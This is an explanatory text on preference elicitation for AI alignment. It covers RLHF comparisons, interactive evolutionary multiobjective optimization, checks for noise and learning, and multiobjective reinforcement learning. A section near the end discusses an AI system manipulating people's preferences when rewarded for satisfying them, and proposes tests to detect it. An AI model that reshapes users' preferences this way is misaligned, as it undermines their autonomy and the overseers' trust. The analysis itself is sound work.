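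A thumbs-up or a choice doesn't show how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this can matter for language models. Suppose two developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt, but one cares most about medical accuracy and the other about style. Their comparisons are identical, but they may want different models, in which case no training method that uses only these comparisons can give both developers the model they want.

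Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Raters reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone. In one experiment, they also asked people which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training with the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training with ordinary comparisons. The amounts contained useful information, although the payments were hypothetical and the earlier experiments on pain relief suggest that the amounts people name can be unstable.

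The proof applies to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Someone who chooses between policies A and B weighs all the prompts together, so that choice does reveal the missing trade-off. In practice, though, a rater might need weeks to decide between two real chat assistants. Short descriptions and scores, like those in the company's table, make the comparison feasible, but raters then judge the summaries rather than the assistants' conduct.

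*When Less Is More* (2025) finds that when graded comparisons, which record how much better one option is than another, are noisy, reducing them to a plain win or loss can recover the ranking more accurately. This applies only to the order of the options, not to the size of the gaps between them. In a user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), sliders for strength of preference did better on quantitative measures than comparisons with an "about equal" button, but users found the comparisons slightly easier. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to infer strength of preference from signals such as how long people take to answer, so that they don't have to be asked for it.

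### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which option a rater prefers, but not why. Well-chosen questions can reveal some of the reasons, but a collection of pairs that somebody else has chosen may not. If raters have compared only A, B and C, which all score 50 on autonomy, their answers contain no information about autonomy's weight. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves a general version of this. A program can learn from error-free answers to predict further comparisons of the same kind, but for many collections of pairs it cannot recover the weights. If the program chooses the pairs itself, it can recover them efficiently, even when some answers are wrong. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) obtains a positive result for fixed collections, but only by assuming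 that the pairs differ in enough ways to reveal every weight.

A reward model that predicts raters' choices well may still have the trade-offs wrong, which matters when training produces answers unlike those the raters saw. One remedy is to ask people directly about their reasons. In the user study for *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), some participants said which mushroom they preferred and also which features they preferred.

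Forced choices also hide what disagreement means. Suppose half of a group picks B over D. The group may contain two firm camps, or everybody may be wavering, or nobody may have a preference and all are guessing because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous one-time choices cannot distinguish these cases. Allowing "I cannot say" reveals how many people have no preference. Asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts:

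disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting disagreement from 0 to 1. If two people disagree half the time but a person changes their own answer only 10 percent of the time, τ is 0.8, which points to two camps. The formula assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. People who remember and repeat their first answer would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

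A choice between two options also doesn't show what people would want if they knew what was feasible. Someone who picks B over A may consider both unacceptable, or may be hoping for 80 on every objective. Zintgraf and colleagues show people only achievable options to avoid raising false hopes, but people still don't learn what else is feasible beyond the options they have seen. Target levels and displayed ranges are better at showing them this.

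Even when the data has no such gaps, the model that developers fit to it can be wrong. When the software recommended D to someone who preferred B to A and C, the error came from the weighted sum, not from the person's answers. Developers make a different mistake if they read a Bradley–Terry model's scores as measures of importance. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone will prefer the corrected answer whether the correction removes a spelling error or dangerous medical advice, so the model scores the two improvements as equally large.

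The training method can also reduce the utility users get from a model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could give its users to the average utility it does give them. When users differ, this ratio is at least about twice as high for RLHF as for Nash learning from human feedback, which also uses pairwise comparisons but looks for a model that no alternative beats. The gap can be far larger if the model must also stay close to its starting point.

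## Running the search while the decision maker answers

So far, the company has chosen from a list of finished policies. More likely, its developers control dozens of settings, such as how readily the assistant declines a request and how often it adds a warning, and have to test each combination to find out its scores. There are too many combinations to test them all beforehand. An evolutionary algorithm can search through them, and the decision maker can steer the search by answering questions while it runs.

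Most algorithms of this kind follow the same loop:

1. Run the evolutionary algorithm for some generations without any preferences.
2. Select a few options from the current population.
3. Ask the decision maker to compare, rank or score them, or to state target levels.
4. Update the model of the decision maker's preferences.
5. Change the rule for which options survive and reproduce, so that it favours those the model rates highly.
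6. Run the algorithm for some more generations under the new rule.
7. Go back to step 2, unless the decision maker is satisfied or the computing budget has run out.

### When to ask, what to show and how far to trust the answers

Early generations consist mostly of poor options, so far from the front that people can hardly judge them. In *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the search therefore runs for a while before the first question. The drawback of waiting is that much of the computation goes to parts of the front the decision maker may not care about.

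Asking too often can also harm the search. The same researchers tried asking every 10, 25 and 50 generations. On a test problem with more than 14,000 false fronts where an algorithm can get stuck, the search tended to settle too early when questions came every 10 generations. When they came every 50 generations, the model learned too little to be useful.

Many algorithms show the decision maker random pairs of options or the pairs that the model currently ranks highest. Showing only the highest-ranked options provides a lot of information about one part of the front, but none about whether the decision maker would prefer another part.

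The algorithm also needs a rule for how much to rely on the preference model. In 2003, Phelps and Köksalan relied on it entirely for some generations at a time, replacing all the objectives with a single estimated weighted sum. Branke and colleagues object that this wastes an evolutionary algorithm's ability to search for several trade-offs at once, and that a few answers aren't enough to determine the weights. Most later designs compare options by dominance first and use the preference model only when neither option dominates the other. With many objectives, though, most comparisons still depend on the model.

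### Steering by target levels

In the earliest designs, the decision maker set targets. Fonseca and Fleming's method, from the early 1990s, used a goal for each objective and gave priority to the objectives whose goals an option had not yet met. Suppose the goal is a score of 50 on every objective. If policy A misses only the harm avoidance goal and policy B scores higher on harm avoidance, B ranks ahead of A, however helpful A is.

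Interactive WASF-GA, the algorithm in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Method* (Ruiz, Luque and colleagues, 2015), also lets the decision maker choose how many options to see. It creates one set of weights for each option requested and puts each set into an achievement scalarizing function, the formula used to find the best match to the targets. The weights determine how much a shortfall on each objective counts. In every generation, the best solutions under each set of weights form the first rank, the second-best form the second, and so on, and the algorithm keeps the highest ranks.

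Suppose the decision maker asks for (60, 60, 50) and wants to see three options. If all shortfalls count equally, B is best. If shortfalls on helpfulness count seven times as much as the others, A is best, and if shortfalls on harm avoidance do, C is best. The decision maker sees all three, picks a favourite, and then stops or changes the targets. Each round takes little computation because the algorithm keeps only as many options as the person wants to see, and the next round can start from the last round's population. Reusing the population helps less if the new targets are far from the old ones.

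### Learning a value function along the way

Other algorithms infer the decision maker's preferences from comparisons or rankings. Deb, Sinha, Korhonen and Wallenius published an influential version in 2010. As Li and colleagues describe it, the decision maker periodically ranks a few well-spread options, and the computer fits a polynomial value function to the ranking. The algorithm then uses this function to modify the dominance rule in NSGA-II so that preferred options are more likely to survive. Fitting the polynomial takes a lot of computation.

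NEMO, the algorithm of Branke and colleagues, uses robust ordinal regression to keep every additive value function that fits the answers. NSGA-II puts all nondominated options in the first rank, but NEMO includes only those that no other option beats under every remaining function. Before any questions, all four of the company's policies are in the first rank. After the decision maker prefers B to both A and C, those two drop to the second rank. D stays in the first with B because some of the remaining functions rank it above B, even though the decision maker has never seen it.

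Within a rank, NSGA-II favours options that are far from their neighbours, and this distance depends on the units of each objective. NEMO instead measures the distance in value, using one representative function from the set. A gap of 20 points on an objective that the decision maker barely cares about then adds little distance, so the algorithm keeps fewer options to cover that gap.

Branke and colleagues tested NEMO with a population of 32 over 200 generations. On a problem with two objectives, NEMO took about 40 generations to find an option as good as the best NSGA-II found after 95. But when NEMO used general additive functions and asked only one question every 20 generations, ten in all, it hardly focused the search.

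### Moving the search directions

A third family of algorithms splits the problem into many smaller searches. In MOEA/D, the best-known example, each small search has a *search direction*, a list of weights w, and looks for the option with the lowest value of

g(x) = maxᵢ (idealᵢ − fᵢ(x)) / wᵢ.

A small weight on an objective increases the penalty for falling short of the ideal point on that objective. With the ideal point at (90, 90, 90), the direction (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) selects A because its small first weight heavily penalizes any loss of helpfulness. The direction (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) selects B. Spreading the directions evenly makes the population cover the whole front.

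The 2018 method of Li and colleagues moves these directions towards whatever the decision maker likes. In the first session, the person scores 2k + 1 options from across the front, where k is the number of objectives. With three objectives, that makes seven. Every 25 generations after that, they score the ten options that the model currently rates highest. A small neural network fits all the scores so far and predicts a score for every option in the population. The directions that belong to the ten best predictions then attract their neighbours:

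new w = w + η(w* − w),

where w* is the attracting direction and η, the step size, is 0.5. Suppose B's direction attracts A's. After one session, A's direction has moved to (0.225, 0.475, 0.30), where it still selects A. After a second, it is at about (0.29, 0.41, 0.30) and selects B. With a step size of 0.2, the change would take five sessions, which leaves more time for the decision maker to correct a mistaken impression.

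The method also guards against bad predictions. If a predicted favourite doesn't look better than the best option the person has scored, the remaining directions move towards that scored option instead.

*Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (Li, Lai and Yao, 2022) replaced the scores with comparisons and reduced the step size to 0.2. Every ten generations, the decision maker compares ten options in all 45 possible pairs, and a neural network learns from the results. With the paper's settings, the network computes the probability that one option beats another exactly as the Bradley–Terry model does. It is therefore closely related to the reward models in RLHF, though it takes objective vectors as input instead of text. The method demands a lot of the decision maker, since 24 such sessions would require 1,080 comparisons. Someone who answers consistently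 could rank ten options with at most 25 comparisons instead of 45.

### Twelve answers and 44,800 options

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, from October 2026, manages with far fewer questions. Its algorithm, DT-PBO-NSGA, learns a decision tree, which divides the possible objective vectors into boxes by asking, for example, whether harm avoidance is at least 42.5. Each box gets an estimated value and a margin of uncertainty. To choose where to split, the algorithm looks for the threshold that best separates winners from losers:

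score = |(pairs with only the winner above the threshold) − (pairs with only the loser above it)| / (all pairs).

The algorithm then sets aside the pairs the split has separated and repeats the procedure with the rest. It selects which options survive by dominance first, then by the value of each option's box, and then by diversity. To choose the next question, it balances asking about options that are likely to be good against asking about pairs that would help refine the tree.

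In one of the benchmark problems, with three objectives, the algorithm runs for 300 generations before the first question. The decision maker then answers four rounds of three comparisons, and the algorithm runs for another 100 generations after each round. With a population of 64, it evaluates about 44,800 options over the 700 generations, 19,200 of them before the first question. The decision maker answers 12 questions and sees at most 24 options, or about one in 1,900.

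Twelve such answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so they could not single out one option among 44,800 by themselves. Dominance eliminates many options without the decision maker's help. The rest of the narrowing relies on assuming that options in the same box are about equally good, so that each answer applies to thousands of options nobody has looked at. This is efficient if the assumption is right, but an error affects just as many options.

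### Does guidance help?

Almost all the evidence comes from *artificial decision makers*, programs that answer the algorithm's questions according to a value function hidden from it. Researchers can repeat a test dozens of times and measure how close the search came to the option the function ranks highest. But unlike people, these programs never get bored, and in most tests they don't learn about the problem as they answer.

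In Li and colleagues' 2018 tests, guidance helped on every problem. On one with three objectives, the median distance between the decision maker's favourite option and the nearest one found was 0.010 with guidance and 0.103 without. With ten objectives, the distances were 0.11 and 0.74. But the conditions were favourable. The artificial decision maker gave exact scores, and would have given 87 of them in a run of 250 generations if the first session came at generation 25. It also judged options by the same kind of formula as MOEA/D uses for its directions, so some direction always led to its favourite. Results got worse when the researchers added random errors to the scores.

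The 2022 study by Li and colleagues compared more methods, on 48 problems with three to ten objectives and 31 runs each. It combined the new preference model with three evolutionary algorithms, and all three combinations beat four earlier methods, including a version of NEMO and the 2018 method, in most comparisons. The best combination used NSGA-II, even though that algorithm usually struggles with many objectives. The learned preferences probably ranked solutions that dominance no longer could. This combination also performed well when Li and colleagues made some of the answers wrong, probably because it still ranked solutions by dominance first.

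*Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether guidance helps by comparing six algorithms guided by target levels with three unguided ones on problems with two to ten objectives. The targets were near the middle or one end of the front, and were either exactly on it, easier to achieve, or out of reach. With two objectives, two of the unguided algorithms easily covered the whole front, and guidance helped little. It became more useful as the number of objectives grew and the unguided populations spread too thinly to cover the part that mattered to the decision maker.

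The results depended heavily on how an algorithm used the targets. Three of the six guided algorithms did better overall than the unguided ones, and three did worse. One of the three that did worse, g-NSGA-II, ranks options that meet all the targets or none of them above options that meet only some. Given targets of 60 on everything, it would rank B first because B meets none, while A, C and D meet one each. With many objectives, few options meet all the targets or none, so this rule hardly guides the search. The three algorithms that did better measured how far each option was from the targets or moved their search directions closer to the targets.

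The researchers also tried a more realistic problem, choosing a portfolio from 58 companies listed in Shenzhen. The objectives were expected return, variance and skewness, which shows whether extreme results are more often gains or losses. The researchers acted as an investor who could set targets three times during a run of about 5,500 evaluations. The first targets were impossible to reach, and the guided populations looked much like the unguided ones. After the investor set more modest targets, two of the guided algorithms found portfolios that beat them. The investor then set a third, more ambitious set of targets and got results close to it. By then, two of the unguided algorithms were also doing well, because they had covered most of the front.

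This resembles how a person might learn from the answers, but the researchers knew what they wanted to demonstrate. Programs gave the answers in all the other tests described here. The 2026 paper leaves experiments with people to future work.

### When early answers narrow the search

Guidance can fail badly if the decision maker answers before the search has found the options that would matter to them. Suppose the early population includes A, C and the policy at (50, 50, 45), but nothing like D. The decision maker prefers C to A, so the algorithm breeds policies similar to C, and the later questions compare only small variations on it. None of the policies shown scores above 50 on autonomy, so the decision maker has no reason to ask for more, and their comparisons give almost no information about how much they value it. They may be content with the final policy even if they would have preferred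 D, and checking the model against their answers would not reveal the problem.

This can happen even if the search has found D. Suppose the decision maker has preferred B to A and B to C, and DT-PBO-NSGA builds a tree from these two answers. It could first split at a harm avoidance score of 42.5, which separates B from A, and then at a helpfulness score of 42.5, which separates B from C. D scores 40 on harm avoidance, so it falls in the same box as A and the algorithm will probably discard it. But the algorithm could equally well have split both scores at 72.5, which also fits the two answers and puts D in the best box with B.

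The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, whose experiments compared DT-PBO-NSGA with two other guided algorithms, using 50 artificial decision makers on each problem. One of the two uses a Gaussian process, and the other, DT-EMOA, uses an older type of decision tree. The table compares the final populations with those of an unguided search, using the artificial decision makers' own scores.

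| Algorithm | Average option, four objectives | Best option, four objectives | Average option, five objectives | Best option, five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-PBO-NSGA | 41% better | 7% worse | 34% better | 22% worse |
| Gaussian process | 48% better | 76% worse | 53% better | 109% worse |
| DT-EMOA | 43% better | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse |

Guidance improved the average option but made the best one worse. The unguided search nearly always found an option close to the decision maker's favourite, while the guided searches concentrated on a region that could narrowly miss it. DT-PBO-NSGA's best option worsened the least because its final population stayed the most spread out. DT-EMOA learns from the differences between options, which assumes that a given trade-off is worth the same everywhere on the front. It did especially badly with artificial decision makers that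 strongly penalized any objective falling below a certain level.

These results seem to contradict those of 2018, where guidance brought the search closer to the favourite every time. The amount of information probably explains much of the difference, since the 2026 algorithms got 16 or 20 comparisons per run with four or five objectives rather than dozens of exact scores. Unguided search also leaves people to find the good option among about 100 widely scattered ones, so the table doesn't show that it is better for them. If they will look at only five or six, a high average may be worth more to them than a better option they never notice.

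Several remedies exist, and they work best together. Waiting longer before the first question gives the search time to find both ends of the front. Small steps help for a similar reason, and the 2022 study found that they usually gave better results. Some questions should also cover options outside the favoured region, even if the model predicts that the person will reject them.

Such questions are possible only if the algorithm has kept those options. DT-PBO-NSGA therefore keeps an archive of nondominated options from across the whole front. The archive is twice the size of the population, and the preference model doesn't affect what goes into it. If the decision maker's answers start to favor a different part of the front, the algorithm merges the archive with the population and continues the search from the merged set. In the company's case, D would stay in the archive after disappearing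 from the population, so a later question could compare it with B.

As with the company's targets, people who set target levels should first see the range of each objective. In one of the 2019 tests, Li and colleagues set targets better than the ideal values on all three objectives. Two of the six guided algorithms returned solutions across almost the entire front, which is reasonable when the request gives no priorities. Three others returned solutions on an edge of the front, so a person who wanted a compromise among the objectives would have seen only extreme options.

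A readable preference model lets the decision maker spot some mistakes directly. In a car design problem with an artificial decision maker, the tree learned after 12 questions that the best cars let the cabin deform by less than 7 centimetres in a crash and weigh at least 1,676 kilograms. But weight was an objective to minimize, and the weight rule appeared only because the safer designs were heavier. A person who read the rule could tell the developers that they would prefer a lighter car if it was just as safe. They could not spot the same mistake by reading a neural network.

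## Checking the answers and deciding when to stop

Suppose the company's software assumes that a weighted sum describes the decision maker's preferences, and the decision maker has just preferred policy B to policy A. No weighted sum ranks B above both A and C, so the software predicts that the decision maker will prefer C to B, but they choose B.

When a person's answer conflicts with an earlier one, they may have clicked the wrong button or changed their mind. The weighted sum may also be the wrong formula for their preferences, or the interface may have influenced their choice, for instance by always listing the same option first. Each cause needs a different response, so the analyst has to find out which one applies.

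| Cause | Check | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask the same question again later, with the options in the other order | Answers switch back and forth |
| Wrong preference model | Predict answers that the model has not learned from | The person repeats their answers, but the model still gets them wrong |
| Learning | Ask early questions again near the end | Answers change once, in one direction, after new information |
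| Influence by the interface | Start again from another option, or change the order, wording or units | The final choice depends on the presentation |

Repeating some questions makes it possible to estimate how often a person answers wrongly. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who contradicts themselves on 18 percent of repeated questions therefore has an error rate of about 10 percent, and even a perfect model would predict only about 90 percent of their answers. Estimating the error rate takes a fair number of repeats, because the same person would show no contradictions on five repeated questions 37 percent of the time. The formula also uses the same error rate for every question, although most errors probably happen when two options are almost equally good.

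The analyst checks the model against held-out questions, whose answers are not used to fit it. In the example, the choice between B and C was the held-out question. If the decision maker picks B again when asked a second time, the error is probably in the weighted sum, and an additive value function with diminishing returns may fit better. Held-out questions should include options that differ on every objective, since choices among A, B and C can't test the weight on autonomy.

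Learning tends to shift answers in one direction, whereas noise shifts them in both. Suppose the decision maker sees D for the first time, realizes how much autonomy an assistant could offer, and then changes six earlier answers, all in favour of more autonomy. Random errors would produce six changes in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time. But a biased interface can also push every answer the same way, so the analyst needs to repeat the process from a different starting point.

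### How people behave in interactive sessions

Loss aversion can make the final policy depend on where the software starts. Suppose someone values a point equally on every objective but counts each point lost as two. If the software starts from B and offers A, they would gain 35 points of helpfulness and lose 25 of harm avoidance, which feels like losing 50, so they refuse. They refuse C and D too. But they would also have refused to leave A, C or D if the software had started there. Each session would end at a different policy, with the decision maker wanting no further changes.

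There is limited experimental evidence that starting points matter. In *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) reviewed 48 experiments from 45 papers, and only one of those experiments measured anchoring. That experiment, which Buchanan and Corner published in 1997, compared GUESS with the method of Zionts and Wallenius on a production scheduling problem with three objectives, using 84 students in four groups of 21. Buchanan and Corner measured the distance between starting points and final choices, and found that the starting points affected the final choices.

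People also seem to stop early. Afsar and colleagues note that decision makers in real applications go through surprisingly few rounds. One plausible explanation, which Korhonen and Wallenius discussed in 1996, is that losses affect people differently from gains, so every further move along the front is stressful. But some people may just have found what they wanted. None of the 48 experiments measured whether anyone stopped too soon.

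There is even less evidence on fatigue. In 1986, Kok had five people try five methods on energy planning problems and found that two of the methods gave them more information than the others. In a recent trial, 16 students and researchers played a Finnish policymaker who had to balance social, economic and environmental sustainability. They used both NIMBUS and the reference point method, in random order, in a session of about an hour. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental activity required at an average of 4.88 for NIMBUS and 3.81 for the reference point method, but the difference was not statistically significant. These studies measured how much effort the methods take, and more effort doesn't necessarily make people's answers worse. An analyst could check whether tiredness affects the answers by comparing how often people contradict themselves early and late in a session.

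Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, from the same research group, then ran a larger experiment comparing NIMBUS, the reference point method and E-NAUTILUS, which starts from a poor point and improves every objective at each step. Each participant used only one method, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another. The questionnaire asked about mental load, how well the method captured participants' preferences and responded when these changed, and satisfaction with the process. It asked separately about confidence in the final choice, since someone may like the result but not want to use the method again. The experiment suggests that methods without trade-offs, such as E-NAUTILUS, may be more suitable for exploring the whole front.

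This fits the 2021 survey's distinction between a learning phase, in which people find out what is possible, and a decision phase, in which they refine a choice. The survey recommends the NAUTILUS methods for learning and classification for deciding. A company could switch from NAUTILUS to classification partway through, and should then interpret inconsistent answers differently. A change of mind is welcome during the learning phase, but during the decision phase it may mean that people stopped exploring too soon.

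### What artificial decision makers can test

Most experiments give little evidence of how people in general behave. Of the 48 in the survey, 30 had human decision makers and the rest used programs. Eighteen of the 30 had only one decision maker, often an author of the method, and only four included experts on the problem.

Most of the artificial decision makers in the previous section answered according to a fixed value function. Such a function is enough to compare and rank options, but it does not determine which target levels a person would ask for, so programs that state targets need extra rules. Some have fixed core preferences and adjust their targets to the current situation. Another picks targets within a cone around its preferred options and narrows the cone over time to imitate learning. Language models can also serve as artificial decision makers.

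Such programs can show whether a method finds a known favourite, misses something better or copes with a particular bias. A researcher could program the double weight on losses, for example, and see which methods still move away from the starting point. But researchers can program only the biases they have thought of, and a program "learns" only in the ways its rules allow. Afsar and colleagues say that only people can show how tiring a method is, whether the interface helps, whether users feel in control and whether the result convinces them. Afsar and colleagues are also unsure whether programs can test for early stopping.

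### When preferences change partway through

Software that always gives every answer equal weight will treat a change of mind as an error. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, tested ways of handling such changes on artificial decision makers. The test problems had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, of which only two mattered to the decision maker. In each of nine rounds, the decision maker ranked five options. In the third round, the researchers changed its preferences by blending each objective that mattered with one that did not. The amount of blending ranged from none to a complete swap.

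After every round, the software looked for the objectives that best explained the rankings and focused the search on them. This improved the final option's average score slightly, from 0.871 to between 0.880 and 0.893. When the search began with all the objectives, the software had narrowed them down to about four by the fourth round, including the two that mattered.

The researchers also compared three ways of treating old answers. Using only the latest round did worst at every level of change. Keeping old answers until a new objective seemed to matter, then discarding them, produced the best final options.

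That rule can miss important changes in how much the decision maker values an objective. The decision maker in the section on trade-offs valued helpfulness more highly at C than at B, but helpfulness and harm avoidance mattered to them at both, so this software would have detected no change. It can also treat an objective as unimportant because the options shown do not vary in it. If it shows only A, B and C, it may stop optimizing autonomy. Shavarani and colleagues add a little random noise to scores that do not vary, which clearly improved results on two of their four families of problems. With a human decision maker, showing them D would be better.

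The same technique can uncover an objective that the company measures but does not optimize, though developers must first think to measure it. If they had recorded honesty scores for every policy, they could check whether those scores explained rankings that the other three objectives did not.

### Looking for what the decision maker has missed

Someone can answer consistently and still never see the option they would like best. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a method that looks for such options. For each objective, the decision maker sets a soft bound, similar to an aspiration level, and a hard bound, a strict limit. A radiotherapy planner might hope to cover 95 percent of a tumour but insist on at least 90 percent. In each round, the decision maker looks at a few options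 and can move one bound.

A component called T-MoSH then relaxes one hard bound slightly and searches for options that would do better on another objective. Suppose the company's decision maker insists on at least 40 for helpfulness, 45 for harm avoidance and 50 for autonomy. Only option B meets all three bounds. Lowering the bound on harm avoidance by 5 points would let in D, which scores 40 points higher than B on autonomy. The decision maker may well keep the bound, but they now know that doing so means giving up those 40 points.

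Chen and colleagues tested the method on 21 online workers, who chose magazine covers from AI-generated images that varied in realism and colour vividness. Each worker used bounds (with T-MoSH), pairwise comparisons, full rankings and partial rankings. By the second round, bounds had led to better options than pairwise comparisons or full rankings, but the differences were barely significant. The lead over partial rankings was not significant. On a five-point scale, the workers rated bounds as more expressive than pairwise comparisons (4.25 against 3.20) but also as requiring more effort (3.75 against 2.75).

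They also said they trusted the method more. The researchers looked for signs of this trust in people's behaviour by dividing the number of the round in which a good option first appeared by the total number of rounds. Someone who stops as soon as they see a good option scores 1. The methods did not differ significantly on this measure, which is doubtful anyway because someone who quits out of boredom in that same round also scores 1.

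Fatigue is another risk. When someone leaves all the bounds unchanged, Active-MoSH treats this as confirmation and increases its confidence in its current estimates. A tired person who clicks through several rounds would raise that confidence without providing any information about their preferences.

People can also catch mistakes if they understand how their answers led to the result. *Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability* (Misitano, 2024) presents three tools for this. R-XIMO helps people set preferences and see how those preferences affected the proposed options. INFRINGER models a person's preferences with readable rules, and XLEMOO uses rules to describe the options that match a person's preferences.

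R-XIMO uses SHAP values, which divide a change in a result among its causes by averaging the effect of each cause over every order in which they could occur. When the decision maker changed their targets from (60, 60, 50) to (40, 40, 80), the proposal switched from B to D and autonomy rose by 40 points. SHAP attributes two thirds of the rise to the higher autonomy target and a sixth each to the lower targets for helpfulness and harm avoidance. Raising the autonomy target alone would have been enough to cause the rise. An explanation like this shows how the software used the targets, but not whether they were the right ones.

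### Learning or manipulation?

Decision analysts generally welcome changes of mind during a session, and the 2021 survey counts learning about trade-offs as a mark of a good method.

*Constructive Alignment* describes the same process in less reassuring terms, as an intervention in how people form preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the two figures are equivalent. Choosing an option also tends to make people value it more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference to begin with. The decision maker's satisfaction with B at the end of a session may therefore come partly from having chosen B, which makes it weak evidence that B was the right choice.

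Both sides agree that people form preferences while answering, so the dispute is about who is responsible for the effect. This question matters little when an analyst has no stake in the answers, but a company that asks people how its own assistant should behave may profit more from some answers than others. The conflict of interest is even greater if developers reward an AI system for satisfying the preferences it elicits.

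*Constructive Alignment* separates what the AI system does from how the interaction presents options and asks questions, and makes designers and institutions responsible for the latter. It also proposes limits on the system's influence. One limit uses the distance

Δₜ = d(average preferences at time t with the system, average preferences at time t under a baseline).

Each change Δₜ must stay below a maximum step, and the sum of the changes must stay within a budget. However, the size of a change doesn't show whether it was legitimate, since someone who sees D for the first time may have good reason to change their mind a lot.

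The paper's other constraints are more useful for this purpose. The system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, people should endorse the outcome in retrospect, and when their preferences are uncertain, the system should keep their options open. An analyst could turn these ideas into tests:

- Ask factual questions before and after the session, such as how high the autonomy score can go. Learning should make the answers more accurate.
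- Give two randomly chosen groups the same facts, but with different starting policies, wording and order. If the facts are driving the changes, both groups should end up making similar choices on average.
- Show people the version of the session that the other group had, and ask whether they stand by their choice.
- Ask again a week later, without the original interface.

The comparison between groups is the hardest test for a manipulative system to pass, but it requires many people and can't show whether a particular person was manipulated. A system could pass the factual test by carefully selecting which true facts to present. It could also pass the retrospective endorsement test by thoroughly reshaping someone's preferences, because that person would then judge the result by the new preferences and approve.

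The paper does not settle which baseline or limits to use, and acknowledges that non-intervention is a poor baseline when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. It also discusses a stricter standard from earlier work by Carroll and others, which allows only influence that is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always meets that standard, but often little else would. Somebody therefore has to decide how much influence is acceptable, and a company with a stake in the answers should not decide alone.

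### When to stop

In 27 of the 48 experiments in the survey, the session ended when the decision maker was satisfied, but only six experiments measured how satisfied or confident decision makers were. Most of the other 21 stopped for technical reasons, such as reaching a set number of generations. Stopping this way may use up the computing budget without establishing what the decision maker wants.

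The checks in this section suggest a stricter rule. The analyst can stop when:

1. the decision maker has seen the range of every objective and at least one good option outside the region they favour;
2. they stand by their main answers when the analyst repeats the questions, and the model predicts held-out answers about as well as they repeat their own;
3. their favourite wins again after a fresh start from a different option; and
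4. no remaining option could beat it by more than a margin they consider negligible, under any value function that fits the answers they stand by.

The decision maker who prefers B to both A and C may be satisfied with B, but one of the additive value functions that fit their answers scores D 20 points higher, so the analyst has to ask about D. If they prefer B to D, and do so again when the session starts from D, they have chosen B over every other available policy, and the analyst can stop without knowing the exact value function. If they prefer whichever of the two they start from, the analyst hasn't found a favourite and should report both.

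People may run out of time or patience before they meet all four conditions, and they should always be free to stop. If they stop early, the company should treat the choice as provisional and keep a list of the alternatives that could still turn out to be better. How strictly to apply the rule depends on the stakes. A policy that will affect millions of conversations justifies a second session on another day, but choosing a magazine cover does not. If developers later add a policy, the analyst can reuse the old answers but has to check whether the favourite is still the best option.

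## Using elicited preferences to train and steer AI systems

A decision maker who settles on policy B has chosen a description of an assistant's behavior and three scores. The company's developers still have to make an assistant behave as described, and they can use the decision maker's answers in four ways.

| Route | What developers do with the answers | How to change the trade-off later |
|---|---|---|
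| Weights in the reward | Multiply each objective's reward by its weight and train on the sum | Train again |
| Targets or constraints | Train until each objective reaches the stated level | Train again |
| Choice among policies | Train several policies and let the decision maker pick one | Pick another |
| Input at run time | Train one policy that receives the weights or targets along with each request | Change the input |

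The first two routes build a preference into the system, while the other two leave it open. Gans shows that building it in by training with fixed weights can push two different cases towards the same score, and no later adjustment can then separate them. For example, an assistant trained to be very cautious might lose the distinction between slightly and seriously risky questions, which the company would need if it later wanted to relax the policy.

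### Agents with several rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. *Multiobjective reinforcement learning* replaces the single reward with a list. At each step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives one reward per objective. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its score on objective i is

Jᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)],

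where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. Adding up rewards over the conversation matters because a clarifying question may be unhelpful now but lead to a safer and more useful answer later. Policies A to D are policies in this sense, and their scores play the part of J.

In 2018 Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that aligning AI with human values is a multiobjective problem. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues restate the case in *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), arguing that if developers combine the objectives before training, they can't see what the agent gives up, explore other balances or change the balance afterwards. If the objectives stay separate, the agent can evaluate each competing priority on its own, and developers can train a range of policies and choose among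 them after seeing what each one does.

Nobody knows the decision maker's value function at the start, and the decision maker may still be forming it. This answers a possible objection, that a single number is enough because anyone with consistent preferences has a value function. The argument is about when to combine the objectives, and doesn't address who should decide how to combine them.

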